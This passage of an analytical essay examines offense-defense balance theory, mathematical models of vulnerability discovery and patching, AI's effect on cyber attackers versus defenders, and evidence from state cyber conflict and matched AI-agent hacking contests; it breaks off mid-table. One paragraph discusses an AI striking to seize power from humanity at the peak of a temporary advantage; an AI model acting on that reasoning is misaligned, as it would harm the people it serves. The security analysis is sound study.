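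### From Jervis to a cost ratio

The *offense-defense balance* is how easy attack is compared with defense. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the idea central to his field with a 1978 article on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself can make its neighbors less safe. If defense is much easier than attack, two states of similar size can both feel secure because neither can conquer the other. If attack is easier, each has to fear the other's army even when neither wants a war.

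Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) turned this into a broader theory. He describes ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely, such as by leading states to arm faster and trust agreements less. One of his two measures of the balance is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. The stalemate argument implies that this probability is low. Van Evera would mostly agree, since he thinks conquest is almost never easier than defense, even in periods he calls offense-dominant. He also finds that mistaken beliefs about the balance have affected the risk of war even more than the balance itself.

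Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $1 billion and an attacker would need to spend $3 billion to take its land, the balance is 3:1. Two states that spend the same amount are then both safe, and either could fall well behind before it was in danger, much as the drawing margin in chess lets a player fall somewhat behind and still draw.

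A cost ratio leaves out *first-strike advantage*, which is what a side gains by attacking first. Jervis counted it as part of the balance, but Glaser and Kaufmann treat it separately. Two firms may each find it cheap to break into the other's network, yet gain nothing by going first, because a break-in doesn't stop the victim from breaking in too. But an air force that is hard to beat when on alert may be easy to destroy while its planes are parked, so its enemy can gain by attacking first.

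First-strike advantage and the offense-defense balance still interact. Van Evera imagines a surprise attack that turns a 1:2 disadvantage in forces into a 2:1 advantage. That would be enough to conquer if an attacker needs 1.5:1, but not if it needs 3:1. In the stalemate argument, first-strike advantage bears on the third premise, that neither side gains a decisive edge by moving first. The cost ratio bears on the fourth, that each side can hold an undecided outcome.

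### Why a single ratio isn't enough

If $3 million spent on attack is just enough to overcome $1 million spent on defense, $6 million may be more or less than is needed to overcome $2 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of a defender building a wall along its border. Half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, but a complete wall may be very hard to get past, so the second half adds far more security than the first.

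Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that something similar happened in 1940. France had built the Maginot Line, a string of fortifications, along part of its eastern border, but had not extended it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany attacked through the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that if both countries had spent twice as much, the defense would plausibly have done notably better.

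Garfinkel and Dafoe describe such cases with a *contest success function*, written *F*(*A*, *D*). It gives the degree of success an attacker can expect from investing *A* against a defender who invests *D*. Success can mean square miles captured, secrets stolen or the probability of winning. The function shows how well an attacker does when both sides invest the same amount, and how that changes as the amount grows.

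*Offensive-then-defensive scaling* is the pattern in which equal growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it in simple models of the search for software flaws and the invasion of a country.

### The software model

A *zero-day* is a flaw in software that the people who make and use it don't know about. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows. In the model, an attacker acquires a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. The defender here is everyone with an interest in fixing the software.

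Let *N* be the total number of flaws, *A* the attacker's effort and *D* the defender's, where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. Both sides search at random, and no new flaws appear. The expected number of zero-days the attacker holds is

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. The table below shows the results for ten flaws and equal effort, except for the last column, which shows how much effort the attacker needs per unit of the defender's effort to expect one zero-day.

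| Effort on each side | Share of flaws the defender misses | Zero-days the attacker holds | Attacker's cost of one zero-day, per unit of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | Impossible |

The two sides are equal in every row, but growth from one unit to five nearly triples the number of flaws that only the attacker finds, and growth from five to ten reduces it to almost none. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the early effect *gap exploitation* and the later one *defensive saturation*. Gap exploitation occurs because two people searching at random rarely find exactly the same flaws, so as both find more, the attacker finds more that the defender has missed. Defensive saturation occurs because the number of flaws is finite, and once the defender has found nearly all of them, hardly any are left for the attacker alone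 to find.

The decline matters less if the attacker needs only one way in. Suppose each side finds five of the ten flaws. The attacker has no flaw that the defender missed only if both find the same five, a 1 in 252 chance. If each side finds nine, the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding the one the defender missed, which is the same as its chance of finding a missed flaw when each side finds only one.

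Larger systems are harder still to saturate. If software has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 99 percent of them, the attacker can expect to have about ten that the defender missed. A company that a single flaw could ruin may therefore reach the later, defensive stage only when its search is almost perfect. The formula also treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, which leaves out the time it takes to install a fix.

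### The invasion model

In the second model, an army tries to break through a defended border with *N* points where it could strike, and the defender doesn't know which points it will choose. The attacker can send only a limited number of troops to each point, because crowded troops get in each other's way and make easy targets for artillery. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the defender's best plan is to spread its forces evenly, and the attacker's is to fill as many points as possible to that limit.

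Fighting from behind cover is easier than advancing, so a defender at any one point can stop a larger force. Suppose one unit of defenders uses up two units of attackers, there are ten points, and at most one unit fits at each. The table shows the results for armies of equal size.

| Units on each side | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Attackers who get through at each attacked point | Total who get through |
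|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With five units, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the one unit that fits there. An attacker with 100 units would do no better, because the extra troops would not fit. So once the front is saturated, the defender's drawing margin is unlimited. If the defender has only four units, the margin is much smaller, since even an equal attacker gets 0.8 units through.

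This defender needs only half the maximum density at each point because of its 2:1 advantage. Under the military rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, about 3.3 units would be enough. In the software model, the defender has no such advantage and must find every flaw.

Military analysts had noticed the pattern before. Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that a defender needs a certain density of troops to cover a front without gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe also point to a 1991 model with several dozen parameters, in which adding forces on both sides helps the attacker at low force levels and hurts it at high ones.

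The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate how growth on both sides can favor the defender. A long Allied disinformation campaign about the landing site forced Germany to spread its troops over many possible sites. Even so, the Allies suffered several times as many casualties as the Germans. Troops crowded each other on Sword Beach, so the Allies may have been close to the maximum useful density of attackers. With much larger forces on both sides, Germany could have defended every likely beach more easily.

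Both models cover a single round, so they leave out reinforcements and repeated waves of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that adding rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but they haven't explored this in depth.

### Overlap and new gaps

Both models depend on the attacker finding gaps where the defender isn't looking. If two rivals use the same AI model to search for flaws, they may look in the same places and find the same flaws. This helps the defender, because a flaw that both sides find is useless to the attacker.

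Suppose again that each side finds five of ten flaws. If both search at random, they have 2.5 in common on average, which leaves the attacker with 2.5 zero-days. If they have four in common, the attacker holds one, and if the two lists are identical, it holds none. With complete overlap, the attacker's zero-days equal the number of flaws it finds minus the number the defender finds, or zero if the defender finds at least as many. If both sides put in equal effort, the attacker is then left with none, however great that effort is.

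Complete overlap is therefore the best case for the stalemate argument in this model, but stalemate still depends on the two efforts staying equal. If the attacker finds six flaws and the defender finds five, the attacker holds one zero-day with complete overlap, compared with three when the searches are random.

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it possible that highly optimized tools would find the same flaws more often than human searchers do. The evidence on human searchers suggested little overlap. The security researcher Eric Rescorla claimed in 2005 that when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker is unlikely to have found the same one, and a 2017 study by the RAND Corporation supported this claim but did not settle it. The random-search model also predicts little overlap when both sides find only a small share of the flaws. If there are 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker expects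 to have 9.9 that the defender has not found, so the defender's work has barely helped.

Saturation, where both sides have found every flaw, lasts only until new flaws appear. At equal effort, the expected share of flaws that only the attacker has found peaks at a quarter, when each side has found half. Suppose both sides have found all ten flaws and an update adds eight more. When each has found four of the new ones, the attacker can expect to have two that the defender hasn't found. Faster tools on both sides shorten the exposure but don't lower the peak. With weekly updates, the defender is exposed for about a day each week if a full search takes a day, and continuously if it takes a month.

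Lengthening the front has a similar effect. In the invasion model, five units can hold a front of ten points against any attacker. If the front grows to 20 points, those five units put only a quarter of a unit at each point, and an equal attacker can get 2.5 units through. On the ten-point front, an attacker facing an equal army could get at most half that many through, whatever the size of the armies. A company lengthens its front whenever it connects a new supplier or a new kind of device to its network.

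Some contests may never reach saturation. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor succeeds 90 percent of the time, and every missile that isn't intercepted hits the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and 100 against 100 produce ten. Equal growth keeps helping the attacker unless the ship can fill the air around it with interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it can, because the interceptors would interfere with one another. They think saturation is more plausible for defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate and each take on several attackers in turn, but they are far from certain.

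New technology can create a new kind of conflict, change how an old one works, or let both sides do more of what they already do. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this last effect to matter increasingly with AI, because copying software costs little. If so, even when two rivals have equally good AI, we can't tell whether the defender will hold out without knowing how much of the target each can cover.

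### Doubts about the concept

Jack Levy argued in 1984 that the offense-defense balance is too vague a concept to be useful. Some writers used it to mean the ease of conquering territory, and others the characteristics of weapons or the resources an attacker needs. Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio answers much of this complaint, because everyone who uses it means the same quantity. But if the ratio changes with spending, as in the models above, one number can't describe a whole era or technology.

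A related problem is that every pair of rivals has its own balance. For centuries, attacking across the English Channel was harder than attacking across the border between France and Germany. The balance can also depend on which side attacks, for example if one country is protected by mountains and its neighbor has open plains.

Other critics think strategy and politics matter more than technology. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2021) gives several examples that support this view, although it keeps the concept of an offense-defense balance and defines it broadly enough to include strategy and politics. In 1940, for example, both France and Germany had tanks, but Germany put nearly all of its armor in ten independent divisions that could race ahead, while France attached more of its tanks to infantry units.

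Even a threat can shift the balance toward offense or defense. In 1258 the Mongol ruler Hulagu Khan destroyed Baghdad after its caliph defied his demands. Two years later he sent a similar ultimatum to the Mamluks of Egypt. Their sultan used it to persuade his soldiers that they had to win or die, and they annihilated the Mongol force.

The stalemate argument assumes that both sides play near their best. That would rule out mistakes like the French use of tanks, but not differences in geography, alliances or willingness to fight. Van Evera counts alliances among the causes of the offense-defense balance, so a state could suddenly become easier to conquer because an ally deserted it, even if its AI and army stayed the same.

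### Is easy attack the worst case?

Most writers on the subject think that states are worse off when attack is easier. Bressler and colleagues argue that the worst case lies in the middle. In their model, two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and then decide whether to attack. A war eliminates one of them. If the attacker has arms *a* and the defender has arms *d*, the attacker wins with probability

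*ma* / (*ma* + *d*),

where *m* measures how much the situation favors attack. When both sides have the same arms, an attacker wins 25 percent of the time if *m* is 1/3, 50 percent if *m* is 1 and 75 percent if *m* is 3.

If *m* is very low, a small army is enough to deter an attack, so peace is cheap for both states. As *m* rises, each has to spend more to deter the other, until war looks better than paying for peace. These wars are very costly at first, because extra arms make the most difference when *m* is near 1. An attacker with 10 percent more arms than the defender gains 2.4 percentage points in its chance of winning when *m* is 1, but only 1.7 points when *m* is 3 and less than one point when *m* is 9. As *m* rises further, states spend less on arms and wars end sooner. The two states' combined welfare therefore falls and then rises, though it is highest when defense is strongest.

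Bressler and colleagues compare the middle of this range to Japan's civil wars between about 1467 and 1600, when warlords could seldom conquer and hold large areas. New weapons and better military organization eventually made conquest easier, and a long peace followed unification. By analogy, a deadlock between matched sides may do them more total harm than a quick victory by one of them.

That conclusion is about the states' combined payoff. The loser gets nothing from then on and doesn't share in the winner's savings on arms. The result also requires states to put enough weight on the present, because perfectly patient ones would spend everything they have on a war that could win them control forever. It also fails if war is so destructive that even certain victory isn't worth it, as may be the case when both sides can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

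The researchers also caution that leaders have often overestimated how easy an attack would be. Iraq, for example, expected a quick victory when it invaded Iran in 1980 but fought a war of attrition for years.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon suggests another reason to doubt that easy attack leads to war. When attack is easy, a war is more likely to end in total defeat for one side, so cautious leaders may avoid starting one. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few leaders in history have reasoned this way. Two AI systems that calculated risks more coldly might fit Fearon's argument better, although nobody has tested that.

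### Does the balance ever change much?

All of this might matter little if the balance barely moves in practice. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) finds little historical evidence of large shifts, even after technological revolutions. Computing became about ten million times cheaper, yet neither hackers nor defenders gained a dominant advantage. Tabarrok also cites death rates from war, which have shown no clear long-run trend.

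One possible explanation is that defenders respond to what they stand to lose. The essay *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* gives the example of $10,000 worth of drones that can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The carrier's owner will respond, because any countermeasure that costs less than $10 billion is worth buying. The more valuable the target, the more it is worth spending to protect it. This works only if an effective countermeasure exists and the owner can get it in time.

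Cullen O'Keefe, replying to Tabarrok in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024), argues that war deaths don't measure the balance. Wars should be more common when attacking is easy, but they can be longer and deadlier when defense is strong, as in the First World War. He proposes looking at territory instead. Four countries now control about 30 percent of the world's land, while 100,000 years ago the four most powerful groups surely held less than 1 percent. That suggests attackers have often won and kept what they took.

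His other main objection, which is more relevant to matched rivals, is that a stable average over centuries doesn't help a society that is conquered during a brief period when attack is easy. O'Keefe is thinking of an AI trying to seize power from humanity, and he notes that a temporary advantage gives its holder a reason to hurry. The same reasoning applies to offensive-then-defensive scaling. If equal growth will eventually protect the defender, an attacker does best to strike near the peak of the offensive advantage, and a defender who loses then won't benefit from the later protection.

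We may not be able to predict when such a peak will come. Past forecasts of shifts in the balance have often been wrong, as an essay in War on the Rocks points out.

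## Why attackers and defenders with the same AI may not be evenly matched

The software model in the previous section gave attacker and defender the same job, searching for flaws. In practice, a defender also has to repair the flaws it finds and keep its business running, while an attacker has to turn a flaw into a break-in. If an AI model helps more with one side's job than the other's, two sides running the same model do not have matched positions, and the second premise of the stalemate argument fails.

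Researchers disagree about which side AI helps more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a review from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, collects nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. According to the review, scholars tend to think attackers have the advantage, but there is no consensus.

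### The case for the attacker

An attacker needs to succeed only once, so it can tolerate far more mistakes than a defender can. If an AI model succeeds at a break-in 1 percent of the time, an intruder who tries it on 300 companies has a 95 percent chance of getting into at least one. On a network with 10,000 genuine logins a day, a defending model that wrongly rejects 1 percent of them would block 100 a day, and the company would probably switch it off.

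When failed attempts cost little, more targets also become worth attacking. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that a shortage of skilled people used to limit attackers to valuable targets or generic attacks. If an attempt costs $5,000 in skilled labor and brings in $100,000 one time in 100, the attacker loses $4,000 per attempt on average. If AI cuts the cost to $50, the attacker gains $950 on average at the same success rate. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, think this will most hurt "trailing-edge" organizations, which spend little on security, often because they assume nobody will bother to attack them.

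Testing and installing patches also takes time. Hospital systems take 471 days on average to deploy a fix, according to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025). An AI that cut the time to find a flaw from a month to a day would shorten a hospital's exposure by only about 6 percent. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

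Defenders also have to keep their systems running. They can't let an AI tester crash the payroll system to see whether an attacker could, but attackers face no such limit, as *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) points out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says there are no standard methods for checking the quality of AI tools. This slows adoption by defenders in sectors where reliability is essential, but not by attackers.

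All this assumes an attacker who doesn't mind failing. A criminal gang that is willing to hack any of 10,000 companies loses little when most of its attempts fail. A spy agency that wants one particular ministry's files may get only a few tries before the ministry notices and tightens its security. *Cybersecurity AI* argues that attackers don't necessarily have the advantage, citing competitions where attackers and defenders faced the same conditions, though it acknowledges that real companies have old systems and are slow to fix them.

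### Chismon's argument

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. His NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, and an AI agent that learns by trial and error can use that signal. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) says that defenders have no equivalent. A quiet month may mean that the defenses work, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder got in unnoticed.

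Mistakes also do more harm to the defender. A failed attack usually does the attacker no harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can take down the system it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defense that causes the same outage.

Much of the delay comes from waiting for people to approve and schedule the work, which a better AI model doesn't do for them. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) cites Chismon's examples: getting a budget to replace an old server, finding a time when the systems can go down for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break.

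If Chismon is right, two sides could run identical models and still be unequal, because one lets its agents work through the night while the other waits for human approval. But his argument is about the present, and defenders could remove some of the obstacles. A company can create the missing signal by attacking a copy of its own network. It can also let agents act alone when a mistake would be easy to undo, for example when disconnecting one laptop for an hour. Chismon's framework for judging automation considers how easily an action can be undone, how far it reaches, how much damage it could do, how critical the system is and how predictable the result is. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarizing threat reports for human analysts, and accepts that safe autonomous defense is an unsolved problem.

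Requiring a human signature is also partly a choice. A board that lost more to slow approvals than to faulty patches would have reason to drop the requirement.

### The case for the defender

One of the defender's advantages is that it can usually read the source code of software it wrote, which an outsider may have to reconstruct. In the earlier example with ten flaws, where each side found five, the attacker would on average know 2.5 that the defender had missed. If access to the code let the defender find eight with the same effort, that average would fall to one. This advantage disappears for open-source software, which attackers can read too. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports that the NCSC expects attackers to use AI extensively on open-source software.

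The defender also decides how its network is laid out. If a break-in at one point opens everything, the attacker needs only one flaw. But suppose an intruder has to get past five separate barriers to reach anything valuable, and the defender has a 30 percent chance of catching it at each. Being caught once is enough to stop the intruder, so only about 17 percent of intruders get through.

Software makers can search before they release anything, while attackers have nothing to search. Murphy and Stone give the example of SQLite, a widely used database engine, where Google's AI found a flaw that human reviewers had missed and the developers fixed it before release. AI companies can extend this head start by giving defenders a new model first, as Anthropic did in the program studied by Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

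A defender's most ambitious option is to remove whole classes of flaws. A company can rewrite old software in a programming language that rules out certain memory errors, or use *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. A proof covers every possible input, including cases the defender might have forgotten to test. Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took tens of person-years, and each update can require new proof work. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce this work. But a proof protects only the property that somebody thought to state, and it doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password.

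*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a defending model will tend to have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the software if both learned from the same kind of code. An attacker running the defender's model would probably share those blind spots, but one running a different model of equal strength might not, and so might find flaws that the defender misses.

Most of these advantages belong to large organizations that write their own software. A hospital that buys its software can't rewrite it and may not be able to see the code. With equal access to AI, Google could therefore be well matched against its attackers while a hospital is badly outmatched.

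### Can a defender close every weakness?

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when finding and fixing weaknesses is enough. They study attacks on AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any list of weaknesses that a defender can test for.

Suppose there are *N* weaknesses. In each round of testing, every weakness that is still open has a chance of at least *ε* of turning up. The defender fixes whatever turns up before the next round, and later updates never undo a fix. After *t* rounds, the chance that a particular weakness is still open is at most (1 − *ε*)^*t*. The chance that at least one of them is open can't be larger than the sum of these chances, so it is at most

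*N* × (1 − *ε*)^*t*.

The chance that any weakness remains shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on, so the defender eventually closes the whole list with probability 1. For 1,000 weaknesses and a 1 percent chance of finding each per round, 991 rounds are enough to be 95 percent confident that none is left. About 460 rounds close 99 percent of them, and the remaining 530 or so are needed mostly for the last ten. The total depends much more on how well the defender searches than on how many weaknesses there are. Doubling the number of weaknesses raises it only to 1,060 rounds, but halving the chance of finding each raises it to 1,981.

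Fixing the shared cause of several weaknesses saves a lot of work. Suppose each round tests one of 1,000 weaknesses at random, including those already fixed. Fixing them all one at a time takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If they fall into 100 groups of ten, and one fix closes a whole group, the average drops to about 520.

The assumptions are hard to meet. Testing can't find a flaw in the defender's blind spot, however long it lasts, so the defender never fixes it. Murphy and Stone note that bug fixes can themselves introduce new flaws. Majumdar and Chavan show that unreliable repair only slows the defender down, as long as a failed fix doesn't undo earlier ones.

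Their result changes if the list keeps growing. The defender still closes each weakness eventually, but there can always be another one open. Suppose one new weakness appears each round and the defender again finds each with a 1 percent chance per round. A weakness then lasts about 100 rounds on average, so about 100 are open at any time. Better AI could raise the chance to 10 percent and cut the number to about ten. But if AI also helped the company write software, and so add weaknesses, ten times as fast, the number would go back to about 100.

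### When defense deters attack

An attacker may find a weakness in round 50, long before round 991, so Majumdar and Chavan add an attacker who sees how much the defender has invested and then decides how hard to search. Both race to find the same weakness. The opportunity is gone if the defender finds it first; otherwise the attacker profits until the defender repairs the damage.

Let *m* be the rate at which the defender finds the weakness and *μ* the rate at which it repairs a break-in, so that a break-in lasts 1/*μ* days on average. The attacker gains *v* for each day inside, and each unit of search effort costs it *c* and adds *r* to its own rate of discovery. The first bit of effort raises its chance of winning the race by *r*/*m* per unit, and a win is worth *v*/*μ*. Searching isn't worth starting if the product of these two is no more than *c*, which means that

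*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* / *c*.

Further effort brings smaller gains, so an attacker who doesn't profit from the first bit won't profit from more.

If *v* is 4 and the other quantities are all 1, the right side is 4 and the left side is 1, so the attacker searches and wins half the races. The defender can deter the attacker by raising both *m* and *μ* to 2, which takes two extra units of capability, or by raising one of them alone to 4, which takes three.

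Deterrence may still cost more than it saves. If a break-in costs the defender 8 a day, deterrence is the best plan when an extra unit of discovery costs at most 1 or an extra unit of repair speed costs at most 0.25. If those units cost 1.5 and 2 respectively, the defender's best plan is to buy a little of both and accept losing one race in three to the attacker.

By the same formula, if AI doubles the speed at which each side searches and nothing else changes, the attacker in the example still wins half the races. If AI also doubles the speed of repair, the attacker wins only 29 percent. Equal gains in search cancel out, so in this model the defender benefits only if it can also repair faster. Hospitals and boards that need months to approve a change may not benefit.

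### Two bottlenecks

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic result with a model in which new flaws keep arriving. The defender has to discover each flaw, and patches the discovered ones in order. Each attacker using a flaw attracts other attackers, and leaves after exploiting it. Mathematicians call this kind of population growth a branching process.

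The average number of exploits per flaw depends on three rates. *Attack growth* is the rate at which each attacker attracts others, minus the rate at which attackers leave. The *discovery rate* is how quickly the defender finds a given flaw. *Spare patching capacity* is the rate at which the defender can patch flaws, minus the rate at which new ones arrive. The average is finite only if the discovery rate and spare patching capacity are both higher than attack growth.

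Suppose the number of attackers using a flaw grows by 10 percent a day, while the chance that the flaw is still open falls by 5 percent a day. The expected number of attacks on a given day then rises by 4.5 percent a day, so the expected total over all future days is infinite. Most flaws still attract few attacks, but the rare ones that stay open unusually long attract so many that they dominate the average.

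In one example, Cosandal and colleagues then double both sides' AI capability. The attackers attract other attackers and find flaws twice as fast, and the defender discovers and patches them twice as fast.

| | Before | Both sides' AI doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Attack growth | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | No limit |

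Attack growth is the rate at which attackers attract others minus the rate at which they leave. The doubling raised the first rate from 0.40 to 0.80 but left the second at 0.25, so attack growth more than tripled, from 0.15 to 0.55. Spare patching capacity rose sixfold because it is also a difference. The discovery rate only doubled, and attack growth overtook it.

The example shows that equal improvement can hurt the defender, but whether it does depends on which rates AI speeds up. If every rate doubled, including the rates at which attackers leave and new flaws appear, the same contest would run twice as fast and the average would stay at 34. The average can be infinite only if attackers never lose interest in a flaw. In the paper's other version, where their interest fades, it is always finite.

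The defender could also move effort from patching to discovery. Cosandal and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total, the best split makes the discovery rate equal to the spare patching capacity. In the doubled case both would be 0.85, and the average would fall to about four exploits per flaw. A real company may not be able to shift effort this way, since the people who approve and install patches aren't the ones who find flaws. If AI sped up discovery but not patching, spare capacity would stay at 0.20, and attackers with AI only 12.5 percent better than before would reach it.

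### What would make the roles equal

Two sides with the same AI search for vulnerabilities about equally well, so they would be nearly evenly matched if the defender could act on what it found as quickly as the attacker can. For that, the defender would need fixes that install within hours and defensive agents that can act without approval because their mistakes are easy to undo. It would also have to check its software, or prove it correct, faster than it adds new code. Even then, the balance would depend on what the attacker stands to gain. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, if a target is worth ten times as much, the product of discovery and repair rates must be ten times as high to deter the same attacker, so a bank is less safe than a bakery with identical defenses.

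Two rivals can also be evenly matched when the roles are unequal, if each plays both, just as the simplified poker game became fair once the players took turns in each role. Two states that run the same AI, have similar networks and can attack each other are evenly matched even if attack is much easier than defense. That alone doesn't produce a stalemate, because both may break in. Whether either wins then depends on whether a break-in can stop the victim from striking back.

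## What cyber conflict has shown so far

States have been breaking into each other's networks for decades, and the victim has nearly always been able to carry on and strike back. This supports the stalemate argument less than it first appears to, because most of these conflicts were between unequal sides and AI agents have played a large part only since about 2025.

### Conflict between states

The best-known case is Stuxnet, the attack on an Iranian uranium plant that became public in 2010. David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and kept enriching.

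In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton concluded that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. By a cost ratio like Glaser and Kaufmann's, defense had the advantage. Stealing data from a badly run network can be cheap, but causing precise physical damage takes detailed knowledge of the target and a skilled organization to plan the attack. Slayton also estimated that each side valued what was at stake at roughly a hundred times what it spent, so the expense probably deterred neither. A defender with a favorable cost ratio can therefore still be attacked by an enemy that cares enough about the result.

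In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011. They found cyber conflict in only 20 pairs, and most of it was mild. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), they and Benjamin Jensen examined 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014. Roughly one in twenty led the target to make a concession.

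These counts include only operations that became public, and a government that gives in to a hacker's threat has good reason to hide it, so the true rate of concessions could be higher. A bigger problem with using the data to support the stalemate argument is that many of the pairs, such as the United States and Iran, were badly matched. Concessions were rare even when one side was far stronger, so equal skill can't be the main reason for the lack of winners.

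### Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the first chance to see a major cyber power use its hackers in a full-scale war. About an hour before the invasion, an attack on the satellite company Viasat cut off service to several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In December 2023 another attack left about 24 million subscribers of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, without service for days, but neither attack changed the course of the war.

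Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment studied the first ten months of the war in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022). He concluded that destructive cyberattacks may have helped the initial invasion modestly but did negligible damage afterward. Russian hackers probably spent more effort gathering intelligence, but he thought that brought Russia little military benefit either.

The results were similar in earlier fighting in eastern Ukraine. *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, compared the timing of cyberattacks and physical violence there and found that hacking by either side had little or no effect on the fighting.

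Ukraine was weaker than Russia in cyberspace when the war began, but it had years of practice at repairing damage and a lot of help from Western governments and software companies. A weaker defender that can restore service within days may be able to hold out indefinitely. In terms of the previous section's models, Ukraine's fast repairs made up for much of what it lacked in prevention.

### Three explanations

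In *Cyber War versus Cyber Realities* (2015), Valeriano and Maness argue that governments avoid severe cyberattacks because they fear retaliation, harm to civilians and the reuse of their own tools against them. This may explain why Russia did not shut down power grids in NATO countries. It is a less convincing explanation of Russia's conduct inside Ukraine, where it was already bombing power stations.

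Another explanation is that serious attacks are difficult. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer argues that an attacker who wants an operation to be fast, destructive and under control usually has to give up some of one to get more of another. The Kyivstar attack fits this argument. The hackers had been inside the company's systems since at least May 2023, seven months before the attack, according to Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service. A missile is a more reliable way to disable a phone network at short notice.

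Joshua Rovner's *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (2019) implies that counting concessions is the wrong test. Rovner thinks most state hacking is espionage, and spy agencies don't expect to win in any final sense. In 2020, Russian intelligence was found to have broken into nine US federal agencies through a tampered software update, and it made no demands. A count of concessions would leave out this operation, though it probably succeeded as espionage.

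These explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If attacks have been indecisive because they are difficult, agents that do the slow work of planning and preparation could make them much more decisive. If the main reason is fear of retaliation, better tools will matter less. If most hacking is espionage, we should expect both sides to steal more secrets without either winning. All three explanations are probably partly true, but evidence from the war in Ukraine supports difficulty and espionage more than fear of retaliation.

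### Matched agents in a contest

*Cybersecurity AI* reports the closest thing to a direct test of the stalemate argument in security, an experiment with 23 hacking competitions. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had one agent to attack the other's machine and another to defend its own, and all the agents ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A team earned points for capturing secret files, called flags, from its opponent and for keeping its own services running.

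Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. In nine of these, neither side captured anything and both kept their services running throughout. In ten of the other 11, the winning team was ahead because its services had stayed up longer, and a break-in decided the remaining match.

The researchers then compared attack with defense across all 46 team entries. The table's last column gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if attackers and defenders truly had equal success rates. By convention, researchers call a gap significant if this probability is below 0.05.

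| What counted as success | Teams that succeeded | Rate | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the other machine | 13 of 46 | 28.3% | |
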